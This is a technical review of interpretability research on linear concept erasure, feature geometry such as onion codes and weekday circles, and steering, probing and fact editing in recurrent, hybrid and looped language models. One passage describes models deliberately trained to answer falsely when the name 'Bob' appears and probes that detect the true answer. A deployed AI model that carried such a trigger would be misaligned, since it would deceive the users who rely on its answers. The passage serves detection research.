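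Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ that changes with position according to a simple formula. When they fixed the parameters that control this change, accuracy at 64 units fell from 87% to 21%.

A learned intervention can succeed even when a network doesn't store features the way the intervention assumes, as Sutter and colleagues showed for flexible alignment maps. The onion intervention is much less flexible, with one vector per symbol and four scaling numbers per unit. But it also succeeds 94% of the time at 1,024 units, where each position has its own subspace. The researchers suspect that it can imitate the large networks' gates, which also close in order. The case for onion representations in the small networks therefore also depends on the failed linear interventions and the gradually closing gates.

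### What linear erasure would do to an onion

Csordás and colleagues did not test concept erasure. What follows is a calculation for the toy model, not an experimental result. Suppose that all sequences have the same length, that tokens are independent, and that all symbols are equally common at every position. Let $e_a$ be the vector for symbol a, $\bar e$ the average of these vectors, and γ the factor 0.4. The state for the sequence $i_1, i_2, i_3, \dots$ is

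$h = e_{i_1} + \gamma e_{i_2} + \gamma^2 e_{i_3} + \dots$

The concept to erase is the first token. The mean state for sequences that start with symbol a differs from the overall mean by

$E[h \mid i_1 = a] - E[h] = e_a - \bar e$.

By the theorem in *LEACE*, an affine edit achieves linear guardedness only if its matrix sends all these differences to zero. But everything that varies in the state consists of the same differences:

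$h - E[h] = \sum_j \gamma^{j-1}(e_{i_j} - \bar e)$.

The edit therefore maps every sequence to the same vector. Linearly erasing the first token also erases all the others, and no affine edit avoids this. In the example with two symbols, LEACE maps 0.76 and every other state to 0.

Oracle LEACE, which uses the label of each example, subtracts only $e_{i_1} - \bar e$. The result is

$\bar e + \gamma e_{i_2} + \gamma^2 e_{i_3} + \dots$,

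which contains no information about the first token and all the information about the others. In the example, 0.76 becomes −0.24. The network does almost the same thing when it subtracts a token it has just output. A nonlinear edit could manage without labels by taking the highest-scoring symbol as the first token and subtracting its vector.

Even with the right information removed, a frozen network would still not behave sensibly. Once the first token is gone, the second has the largest weight, so the network would output it first. Replacing the first token with another symbol at the same scale, as in the magnitude intervention, avoids this problem.

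The first token is an entangled feature, as defined earlier. Its vectors also meet Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation, because the feature "symbol a at position j" always contributes the same vector, $\gamma^{j-1}e_a$. But these features are not linearly accessible, because the vectors for one symbol at different positions are parallel. A linear probe that outputs 1 when a symbol is in second place outputs 2.5 when the same symbol is in first place. Csordás and colleagues count the code as a violation of the linear representation hypothesis because they expect a linear code to give each position its own subspace.

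Real GRUs may be somewhat easier to edit than the toy model, because their units can have different decay rates. If one group of units weights two tokens by 1 and 0.4 and another weights them by 1 and 0.2, the difference between the groups contains only the second token. LEACE could then leave part of that token's information intact. But a linear probe on the 64-unit networks recovered the whole sequence only 1% of the time, and a small neural network did so only 4% of the time, so separating the positions must be difficult in practice.

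The damage also depends on when the edit happens. Just after the toy model reads the first token, its state contains only that token, so LEACE could erase the token before the model reads the others.

### Days of the week on a circle

Nonlinear geometry does not always make erasure difficult. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at the shapes that the model's vectors form within each group. In the transformers GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order.

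They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A location feature, for example, might split into latitude and longitude, which are independent. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because each limits the values the other can take.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the starting day's vector to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

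They did not erase the days, but simple geometry shows what would happen. Put Monday at angle zero on a circle of radius 1 and space the other days evenly. Removing the horizontal direction leaves these vertical coordinates:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

All seven values differ, so a nonlinear classifier can still identify every day. Removing the vertical direction instead would merge three pairs of days, such as Tuesday and Sunday, but the classifier would still be right four times out of seven. Removing the whole plane would remove the circle entirely.

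LEACE finds this plane if every day has its own label. Seven classes could require removing up to six directions, but LEACE removes only two if the seven means lie in a plane. The label "Monday or not" is too coarse to reveal the plane, so LEACE removes only the horizontal direction. In the vertical direction, which remains, the mean is zero both for Monday and for the other days together, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. But Monday is the only day with the value zero, so it becomes a half-hidden feature that a layer could still recognize with a few neurons.

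*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) defends linearity by pointing out that a single day is a linearly separable point even if the week as a whole is not one-dimensional. This separability makes Monday easy to read, but it doesn't guarantee that erasing the direction used to read it removes the information about the day.

The plane is also an approximation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots Mistral's weekday vectors in three dimensions and finds that the circle bends out of the plane. LEACE with seven labels would remove this bend and any linear copies of the day elsewhere in the vector, and would still remove at most six directions.

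### Discrete days and shared planes

If the circle stored a continuous quantity, such as the time within the week, seven labels might not capture all of it. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of such a continuous quantity in Mistral. "Very early on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved a weekday's vector around the ring at an early layer and measured the effect on the model's output. The output barely changed near each day's position and changed quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. Editing the vector at a late layer had smoother effects, but little computation follows at that point.

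They also reproduced the shifts for early and late times. The shifts were at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the vector up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

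These results are encouraging for linear erasure. Seven labels seem to cover what the circle encodes, and removing the plane should barely affect information about the time of day, since 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside that plane.

However, the weekday is partly entangled with its context in this plane. In web text, the preceding words shift all seven day vectors together within the plane, often by more than half the ring's radius. Erasing the plane would therefore also remove information about the context, except for what LEACE can predict from the rest of the vector. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much the model relies on the information about context in the plane.

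We also don't know how much models depend on the circle. Engels and colleagues showed that the circle is enough to determine the answer when the rest of the vector is at its average value, but erasure tests whether the model can still answer without it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition. If the model can derive the day from a number computed this way, the day is also a recomputed feature, and erasing the circle at one layer may not stop the calculation.

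### Counting characters on a curve

Features with more possible values can need more dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input is tokens, not characters.

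When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, even though the count doesn't lie along one direction.

Such a curve is called a feature manifold, and Modell and colleagues describe others. They found that colours and calendar dates lie on loops in OpenAI's text embeddings, and that the years of the twentieth century lie on a bending curve in GPT-2. The years are in almost perfect order, with recent years further apart than earlier ones.

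The number of dimensions an erasure must remove depends on the labels. If the label is the character count as a single number, LEACE with squared error removes one direction, and linear regression can no longer predict the count. The rest of the curve remains. For example, suppose a count t from −2 to 2 is represented as $(t, t^2)$, with all five values equally common. The second coordinate is uncorrelated with t, so LEACE removes only the first. The second still shows whether t is 0, ±1 or ±2, so the erasure hides only the sign of t.

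If every character count has its own label, LEACE has to remove all the differences between the 150 means, which could span up to 149 dimensions. Removing only the six main dimensions would eliminate most of the signal, but the remaining 5% of the variance could still help a linear probe. For the hundred years in GPT-2, LEACE would have to remove at least three dimensions, because the curve visibly bends in three, and at most 99.

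Between these extremes, one could label each count with several functions of it, such as its square and cube. LEACE would then remove at most one direction per function. This would make sense if the next layer is known to read only those functions.

Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing linear erasure on this feature. They set the main dimensions of the curve to zero at one early layer and measured the model's prediction loss. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that the edit was quite precise. In another experiment, they changed whether the model started a new line by replacing the count within the six-dimensional subspace. They edited three adjacent layers at two tokens, so the result does not show that editing a single layer and token would be enough.

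A single edit to the count may well fail, because attention heads in the first two layers compute it together from the lengths of earlier tokens. If developers erase the count after layer 0, heads in layer 1 can still attend to those tokens. The count is therefore probably a recomputed feature too, although the experiments did not test this directly.

Later in the model, just two dimensions contain 92% of the variance in the number of characters remaining on the line. Near the end, the model stores this number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a single linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Controlling only the line breaks may therefore require removing just one direction, even though erasing the count itself takes at least six.

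### Why curved features can support linear reading

Modell and colleagues argue that a model may store a feature along a curve because later layers read it linearly, so a curved feature manifold does not necessarily mean that the model has given up linear reading. If a value z is stored along a straight line, a weighted sum can produce only multiples of z plus a constant. Adding a direction for $z^2$ bends the line into a curve and lets the next layer read both z and its square. Their construction uses p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial in z up to degree p linearly readable from vectors of constant length.

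Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads use the extra dimensions to compare the character count with the line width. These heads rotate the curve for one quantity until it lines up with the curve for the other at a small offset, so their attention is strongest when the count is just below the width. With only one dimension, a head could do little more than multiply the two numbers, and the product doesn't peak near the end of the line.

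The extra dimensions also keep neighbouring values apart. On a straight line, 150 counts with a reliable gap between them would need very long vectors. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid that but take up 150 dimensions, so a curve in six dimensions is a compromise.

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they occupy a linear subspace, though one of more than one dimension. The circles are a much smaller problem for erasure than the onion code, because a user who knows the feature and has detailed labels can find the subspace. Users who assume that every feature is a single direction will remove too little.

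It is unclear how many features have such shapes. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, and the groups for days, months and years all ranked among the 28 most promising. They could interpret few of the others, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists nonlinear interactions between features and features that extend over several interacting subspaces, which a search for circles might miss.

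### Scarce dimensions, recurrence or the task

The GRU results suggest that networks use nonlinear codes when they have too few dimensions for linear ones. Nine positions and 30 symbols give 270 combinations, so a linear code with a direction for each would be crowded in 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 directions, one for each symbol. This resembles the capacity theorem, in which nonlinear decoding requires fewer dimensions than linear decoding.

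But a control experiment shows that lack of space alone does not make a network store features nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that received a blank input at each output step instead of their own previous output. The table compares the two kinds of network, both with 64 units.

| Test (accuracy in percent) | Own outputs as input | Blank input |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence | 97 | 100 |
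| Linear probe for the whole sequence | 1 | 89 |
| Small neural network as probe | 4 | 95 |
| Intervention on subspaces for pairs | 1 | 95 |
| Intervention on magnitude | 87 | 41 |

When the network receives blank inputs instead of its own outputs, its 64-dimensional state holds a mostly linear code, and it does the task slightly better. So 64 dimensions are enough for a linear solution, but networks that feed their outputs back learn the onion code instead. State size does seem to matter at 48 units, where networks with blank inputs did noticeably worse, while those that used their own outputs still reached 95%.

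The feedback matters because it lets the network subtract each token before reading the next. Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by training new decoders on the states of the original 64-unit networks. A GRU decoder recovered 98% of the sequences with its own outputs as input and 25% without them.

Recurrence probably helps too, because a network can easily scale tokens by position by closing its gates. The experiment can't isolate this effect, since it used only GRUs. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in other gated recurrent networks, and possibly in transformers and state-space models, but they did not test these architectures.

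The task may be the most unusual part of the experiment, because a network that repeats a sequence in order never needs the fifth token before it has produced the first four. A language model often needs a particular fact from much earlier in a text, and with an onion representation it would first have to remove everything stored with a larger weight. The paper says that the code cannot provide memory with arbitrary access. Numerical precision also limits the code. If each token has 0.4 times the weight of the one before it, the ninth has about 1/1,500 of the first one's weight. The GRUs still managed with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many units stored the same information.

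Circles and curves appear in transformers, so they don't require a recurrent state. A circle doesn't require the ability to do calendar arithmetic either. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 calendar questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. If so, new architectures trained on the same text may well develop them too.

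Onion codes are less likely to carry over, because they depend on a small state, gradual forgetting and recall in a fixed order. Large recurrent language models have much bigger states than these GRUs, but they also must store far more than nine tokens, so we can't tell from comparing state sizes whether they have enough room for linear codes.

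## Recurrent and state-space language models

Mamba and RWKV gradually forget earlier tokens, as the small GRUs in the repetition task do, but they update their memory more simply. A GRU computes part of its new state by passing the old one through a nonlinear function, while Mamba only scales the old state down and adds new information. Linear methods should suit this kind of memory better. Researchers have successfully steered and probed these models and edited facts in them, but linear erasure seems to be untested.

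### Where Mamba and RWKV keep information

A Mamba layer processes many channels in parallel, where a channel is one entry of the layer's internal vector. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the computation for one channel as

$s_t = \bar A_t\, s_{t-1} + \bar B_t\, x_t$ and $y_t = C_t\, s_t$.

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token t, the short vector $s_t$ is its state, and $y_t$ is its output. The matrix $\bar A_t$ is diagonal, so each entry of the state decays separately. $\bar B_t$ determines how the new token enters the state, and $C_t$ determines how the layer computes the output from the state. In older state-space models, these three were the same for every token. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a selection mechanism that computes them from the current token, so the model can, for example, retain a name and let filler words fade.

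Applying the update repeatedly gives

$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} C_t\,(\bar A_t \cdots \bar A_{j+1})\,\bar B_j\, x_j$.

A Mamba layer's output is a weighted sum of all its inputs so far, with weights that depend on the text. Ali and colleagues therefore describe the layer as a form of attention. Unlike a transformer, which keeps separate vectors for every earlier token, Mamba keeps only a running total.

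The block around this computation is also different from a transformer's. As Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, describe it, the block projects the residual stream in two ways. One projection passes through a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, a smooth nonlinear function and the state-space computation, which outputs y. The other becomes a gate g. The block then adds

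$W_o\,(y \odot g)$

to the residual stream. Mamba stacks these blocks in place of both the attention layers and the neuron layers of a transformer. RWKV keeps the division into two kinds of module. Its time-mixing modules move information between tokens using a form of linear attention, and its channel-mixing modules resemble a transformer's neuron layers.

RWKV's vector-valued state in version 4 became matrix-valued in version 5, which *Eagle and Finch* (2024) introduced. A matrix can work as a lookup table. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, shows how. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, write its memory as

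$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + B_t x_t^{\top}$ and $y_t = M_t^{\top} C_t$,

where $a_t$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Each token writes a value $x_t$ under a key $B_t$, and a later token retrieves the values whose keys match its query $C_t$. If "Alice" and "Bob" have perpendicular keys, a query equal to Alice's key retrieves what the model stored about Alice and nothing about Bob.

Paulo and colleagues explain that Mamba and RWKV can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel because their linear updates are associative, so a computer can group the steps in different ways without changing the result. A GRU's update is not associative. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to interpretability to keep nonlinear functions out of the recurrence. Doing so also avoids one of the risks to linearity discussed earlier, that a memory could lose its consistent concept directions by passing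 through a nonlinear function at every token.

A linear edit can target either the residual stream or the state. Concept scrubbing would need little change to work on the residual stream. *LEACE* edited the input of each transformer block just after normalization. A Mamba block could be edited at the same point, and both of its projections would receive the edited vector. The state is harder to edit because of its size. A layer with 5,000 channels and 16 state values per channel has a state of 80,000 entries, so the covariance matrix for a LEACE edit would have 6.4 billion entries.

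### The first broad test of transfer

Researchers steered recurrent language models years before Mamba. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts work from 2019 by Subramani and colleagues, who looked for vectors that would make a frozen LSTM, an older gated network, generate a chosen sentence. They used gradient descent to find these vectors, so the results are weak evidence about whether the LSTM represented individual concepts as separate directions.

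Paulo and colleagues tested more directly whether methods developed for transformers work on recurrent models. For seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, they computed steering vectors from differences in mean activations and added multiples of these vectors to the residual stream.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b (for survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in BTLM-3b (for hallucination). BTLM is a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same dataset, which makes the comparison unusually fair. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. The larger models gave similar results. RWKV version 5 responded less than Llama 2 to steering on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers. These figures come from the layer with the largest effect for each behaviour and multiplier, so they overstate the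 effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

The researchers also computed steering vectors for the recurrent state. Adding one to RWKV's state once, just before its response, was enough to make it write a story about dogs in French, whereas steering the residual stream usually requires adding the vector at every generated token. Steering both the stream and the state had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to the stream already changes what the model writes to its state. The sum would also overestimate the joint effect if the behaviour became less sensitive as steering got stronger.

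Another experiment used the tuned lens, an affine map that converts a middle layer's vector into one from which the model's output layer can predict the next token. The researchers trained a map for each layer of three Mamba models and RWKV version 4. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than those made by applying the output layer directly to the middle vectors. The lens relies on every block adding its output to a shared stream, so its success is some evidence that this stream, rather than attention, makes middle layers linearly readable.

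Finally, the researchers trained versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on easy questions in prompts with "Alice", where the models were supposed to answer correctly, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". Standard supervised probes reached average AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for the correct answer in Mamba, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 in BTLM. The best probe used the difference between class means, which is the direction LEACE has to remove when there are two classes. Its performance depended heavily on the task in both models. In Mamba, its AUROC was 0.98 for sentiment but about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring.

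All the probes read the residual stream, and Paulo and colleagues left probing the state to future work. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports difficulties probing the state of Mamba-130M. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the first eight entries of the raw states differed only in the fourth decimal place. LEACE's guarantee would still hold, because whitening rescales small differences. But when most directions have very little variance, small errors in the estimated covariance can greatly change the edit.

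### Editing facts in Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared how Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer, recall facts. They ran a model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and again with Pelé as the subject. They then copied one vector from the first run into the second and measured how much this restored the probability of "basketball". Across 400 facts, Mamba's residual stream, like a transformer's, mattered most at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

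They also used rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a single fact by changing a weight matrix. ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. For a fact about Emmanuel Macron, the key k is the input to W at the last token of his name. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that would make the model name a different country, then adds a matrix Δ such that

$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v$.

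Because Δ has rank one, it responds to only one direction of the input and can add only multiples of one output vector. ROME edits a neuron layer in transformers, but Mamba has no such layer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of the three projection matrices in Mamba's blocks, using 2,000 facts. Edits to each matrix succeeded over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix $W_o$ worked best and also generalized better to rephrased prompts.

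In a further test, they replaced the model's computation from the subject's vector to the answer with an affine map, as Merullo and colleagues later did in their study of word frequency. The map retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It failed in both models when a relation had many possible answers. The two architectures therefore seem about equally linear in this respect, with similar variation across relations.

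Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that factual recall is localized because models read text in order, and the end of a subject's name is the first point at which a model can identify the subject. If so, other architectures that predict text in order should localize facts similarly. This would suggest that training explains the localization better than architecture does, although the evidence comes from one Mamba model.

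A ROME edit counts as effective if it makes the new answer more probable than the old one, even if a probe could still find the old fact, so a successful edit is weaker than erasure. One of the methods in the study did not transfer well to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can block the information that one chosen token receives from another. In Mamba, the convolution and the nonlinear function after it make it hard to separate one token's contribution from the rest, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from reaching all later tokens at once. They did this by replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average.

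### Scaling activations at a bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, also steer Mamba. They amplify activations at bottlenecks, where the flow of information is too narrow, rather than steering towards a particular concept. In Mamba-130M, breaking the weights into sparsely used components pointed to layer 20 as a bottleneck. There, they selected the 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose activations varied strongly with the step size Δ, which controls how much a new token changes the state.

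They then set each of the 668 to zero and measured how much the model's next-token accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by more than 2% for 435 of them. The intervention multiplies those 435 by 5 and another 155, which had little effect when zeroed, by 2. They chose these factors using general text and kept them the same for all six benchmarks.

The paper reports an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models, but its figures for Mamba-130M are inconsistent. It gives an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, of 17.5%, but an average cannot exceed the largest value. In a separate comparison on IFEval, the steered model's accuracy was 72.5%, the same as without steering. The same treatment at four neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to between 59% and 69%, which shows that the choice of layer matters.

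Even if the improvements are real, they have little bearing on erasure. Multiplying an activation by 5 is a linear edit, but it is reversible, so it removes no information. It also affects 590 of the layer's 768 subspaces, while erasure has to target one concept.

In another experiment, Mohan and colleagues perturbed Mamba's step-size-sensitive subspaces. This raised perplexity on all nine types of fact they tested, by 475% for capitals, while a similar treatment of a transformer raised it for only two types. They conclude that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces. If facts are entangled in this way, removing one could damage others. But the sensitive subspaces make up 87% of the layer, and perturbing that much of it could do the same damage even if each fact had its own direction.

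### Retrieval in hybrid models

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. In the Qwen3.5 family, one attention layer follows every three recurrent layers, and the smaller Granite 4.0 models have four attention layers out of 40. The attention layers store keys and values for all earlier tokens, so these hybrids hold information in a third place.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how hybrid models look up information. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, one attention layer does most of the lookup, and the preceding block of three recurrent layers determines which pair that layer attends to. The researchers showed this by running two prompts with questions about different pairs and copying parts of one run into the other.

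| What they copied | Share of answers that switched to the other question |
|---|---|
| The block's output at the last token | 0.99 |
| The block's recurrent states | 0.99 |
| The recurrent states of either of two earlier blocks | 0.00 |
| The block's input at the last token | 0.00 |

The information about which pair to retrieve was therefore in the recurrent states, not in the vector that entered the block. Erasing it from that vector would probably not change the answer. To keep it out of the states, an edit would have to act earlier, at the tokens where the question names the pair.

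The target is also a recomputed feature, as defined earlier. When Zeng and colleagues removed the block's recurrent computation, the attention layer's weight on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the answer. In Qwen3.5-27B, no edit to a single block could redirect the answer. Edits at one layer may therefore become less effective as models grow, although redundancy did not increase in every larger model. When all the relevant blocks were removed, the 27B model's accuracy stayed at 1.00, but accuracy fell to 0.34 in a 35B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

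Other results suggest that different recurrent designs represent the target in similar ways. Qwen3.5 and Granite use different recurrent layers, but a linear map fitted between the two was enough to transfer the target. Copying the block's output from the 0.8B Qwen model into the 1B Granite model redirected 98% of answers, and copying from Granite into Qwen redirected 91%. This is good evidence that the two representations are linearly related, but it does not show that either is easy to erase, since a linear map also preserves nonlinear codes. For example, if the days of the week were arranged in a circle, a linear map would turn the circle into an ellipse with the days still spread around it.

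Kale and colleagues tested whether recurrent layers can retrieve information on their own. In their stories, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the model must say where the ball is. They ran hybrid models on such stories and, in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, replaced the memory with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. This raised the odds of Alice's new location relative to her old one in four of seven hybrids, by a factor of up to 2.7. Further tests in two of the models showed that the layers found the location by the person's name rather than by the fact's position in the list.

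The other three hybrids showed no such effect, although two of them have the same kind of memory as the four that did. Developers pruned and distilled one of these two into a model that did show the effect. Even closely related models with the same design can therefore use their recurrent state differently, so it is risky to predict editability from architecture alone.

### Why erasure remains untested

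A search of preprints found no study that applies LEACE to the residual stream or state of a recurrent or hybrid language model, though one may exist. The successful experiments with steering, probing and copying do not show whether LEACE would work in these models.

Steering needs only one direction that later layers respond to. If a feature is encoded both linearly and nonlinearly, steering along the linear trace may be enough to change behaviour, but if that trace is erased, the model can still use the nonlinear one. Unlike the form of steering that Gaintseva and colleagues linked to LEACE, the steering by Paulo and colleagues added the same vector to every activation, which leaves the difference between the class means unchanged.

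Probes can detect information that no longer affects a model's answer. Kale and colleagues found that the influence of the name "Alice" on later layers dropped once an attention layer had used it to look up the location. In three hybrid models the influence disappeared, yet a linear probe could still read the name afterwards. The Mamba models that answered falsely about "Bob" are a less clear example of this, because a model might use the correct answer to determine which false answer to give.

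Copying a vector or a state transfers everything in it, including any information encoded nonlinearly. The experiments by Zeng and colleagues therefore show where the information is, but not whether a linear edit could remove it.

Erased information can also return in a network with no recurrent state. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used LEACE to erase galaxies' spatial extent from a transformer's representations, but after one attention step a linear probe could read it almost as well as before the erasure. A recurrent state would be another source from which later layers could restore an erased concept, particularly if the model had processed part of the text before the edit began.

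Editing the state directly avoids that problem but creates another, because the model computes a separate query for each token. As an artificial example, suppose a memory has one coordinate for Alice's location and one for Bob's, with 1 for the garden and −1 for the kitchen. The locations are independent, and each question is about one of the two people, chosen at random. The concept to erase is the location of the person in the question.

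The class means are (0.5, 0.5) for the garden and (−0.5, −0.5) for the kitchen, so LEACE removes the direction (1, 1). If Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, the memory is (1, −1), and the edit doesn't change it. If both are in the same place, the edited memory is (0, 0). No linear probe on the edited memory can predict the answer better than a constant guess. But a layer that looks up the person in the question still gets the right location whenever Alice and Bob are in different places, which is half the time. The readout is linear in the state for any fixed query, but LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover a query that changes with the question.

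Separate labels for Alice's and Bob's locations would solve this, but a real text can mention any number of people. The structure of Mamba-2's memory offers a more general solution. Suppose a matrix P removes the directions for locations from every value, whatever its key. Within one of the layer's heads, where all values decay at the same rate,

$\sum_s w_s\, B_s\,(P x_s)^{\top} = M P^{\top}$ and $(M P^{\top})^{\top} C = P\,(M^{\top} C) = P y$,

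where $w_s$ is the remaining weight of token s. Editing the values before the model stores them, editing the stored matrix and editing the output all have the same effect. Developers could therefore fit a small edit to the output instead of a huge one to the flattened state. In the original Mamba, channels decay at different rates, so editing the values beforehand is no longer equivalent to the other two.

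This edit would remove everyone's location, not just Alice's, and would leave any location information in the keys intact. Mamba can also make a hidden feature linearly readable as it writes to the state. It multiplies $x_t$ by $\bar B_t$, which it computes from the same vector that supplies $x_t$. If that vector stores a class in the magnitude of a number, as in the earlier example, the product can be the number's square, so the state is not linearly guarded even though the input is.

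The linear update has one advantage for erasure. Once the class means of a state are equal, scaling the state down keeps them equal, as long as the decay does not depend on the class. The state then stays linearly guarded until a new token reintroduces the concept. This is not guaranteed in a GRU, because its nonlinear update can turn a difference in magnitude into a difference in means even when no new information arrives.

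## Latent reasoning, looped layers, diffusion and changed residual connections

Mamba and RWKV pass a recurrent state from token to token, while a looped transformer is recurrent in depth, running the same block of layers several times for each token before predicting the next one. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has two ordinary layers, then four that it repeats a variable number of times, then two more. Ouro, another looped model from 2025, runs its whole stack of layers four times.

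Ouro feeds the prompt's vectors into its first loop only, while Huginn starts from random numbers and feeds an encoding of the prompt into every iteration. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design a carry loop and the second a re-read loop.

Looping keeps the weight matrices and residual stream of an ordinary transformer, and it may strengthen the output layer's pressure towards linearity. Ouro's training applies the output layer at the end of every loop. Huginn's training scores only the final output, but it varies the number of iterations, so the state has to be usable at many depths. Wang and Reid (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) applied the output layer directly to intermediate states and measured how often the top-ranked token was the one the model went on to produce. In Ouro-2.6B,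 this happened 64–71% of the time at the ends of loops but only 1–7% of the time inside them. In Huginn, it happened 15–25% of the time throughout the loop. In the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, it never happened more than 9% of the time.

### Reusing an edit across iterations

Huginn applies 68 layers in a row when it runs for 16 iterations. Concept scrubbing would need up to 68 edits, or fewer if an edit fitted at one iteration also works at the next.

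LEACE depends only on the means and covariances of the vectors, so if a layer produces the same vectors in iterations 8 and 9, the same edit erases the concept from both. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 iterations and measured how far each layer's output was from its final value. In Huginn, Parcae and a looped conversion of Llama, each layer's output soon came close to its own fixed point. Ouro-1.4B's outputs kept drifting.

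Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser criterion, counting a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter as long as the first. In the re-read loops, 98–100% of tokens settled. In Ouro, 10–19% settled in the 1.4B model and 93–96% in the 2.6B model, so carry loops do not always drift.

These results suggest that four edits, one for each repeated layer, might cover Huginn's later iterations, but the early iterations would probably need their own edits. Blayney and colleagues trained a new linear probe after every layer application to answer multiple-choice science questions. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose for about ten iterations and then levelled off. Because they trained a new probe each time, the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained at one iteration would still work at a later one.

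Wang and Reid tested transfer more directly by computing the average derivative of the state at the end of an iteration with respect to earlier states. In Huginn, the matrices for iterations 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9991, compared with 0.43 when they misaligned the matrices by one iteration. Matching matrices in Ouro had an average cosine of 0.885. A direction that matters in one iteration of Huginn therefore matters in the same way in another. But this is only indirect evidence that an erasure edit would transfer, because the derivative describes what the layers do with a vector, while LEACE depends on how the vectors are distributed.

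The fixed points are also those of the unedited model. An edit inside the loop changes the input to every later iteration, so the edited loop may converge to a different fixed point or not converge at all.

### What looped models rebuild

Wang and Reid also removed directions from the states. For a word such as a country's name, the derivative gives the direction in which changing the state most increases that word's later score. They took questions the models answered correctly, removed the direction for a concept the answer depended on, and counted how many answers were still correct. In a second version, they removed the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the state. In Huginn, they edited either one or three stretches of late iterations.

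| Place of the edit | One concept direction removed | Ten strongest directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, second loop only | 42 of 42 correct | 6 of 42 correct |
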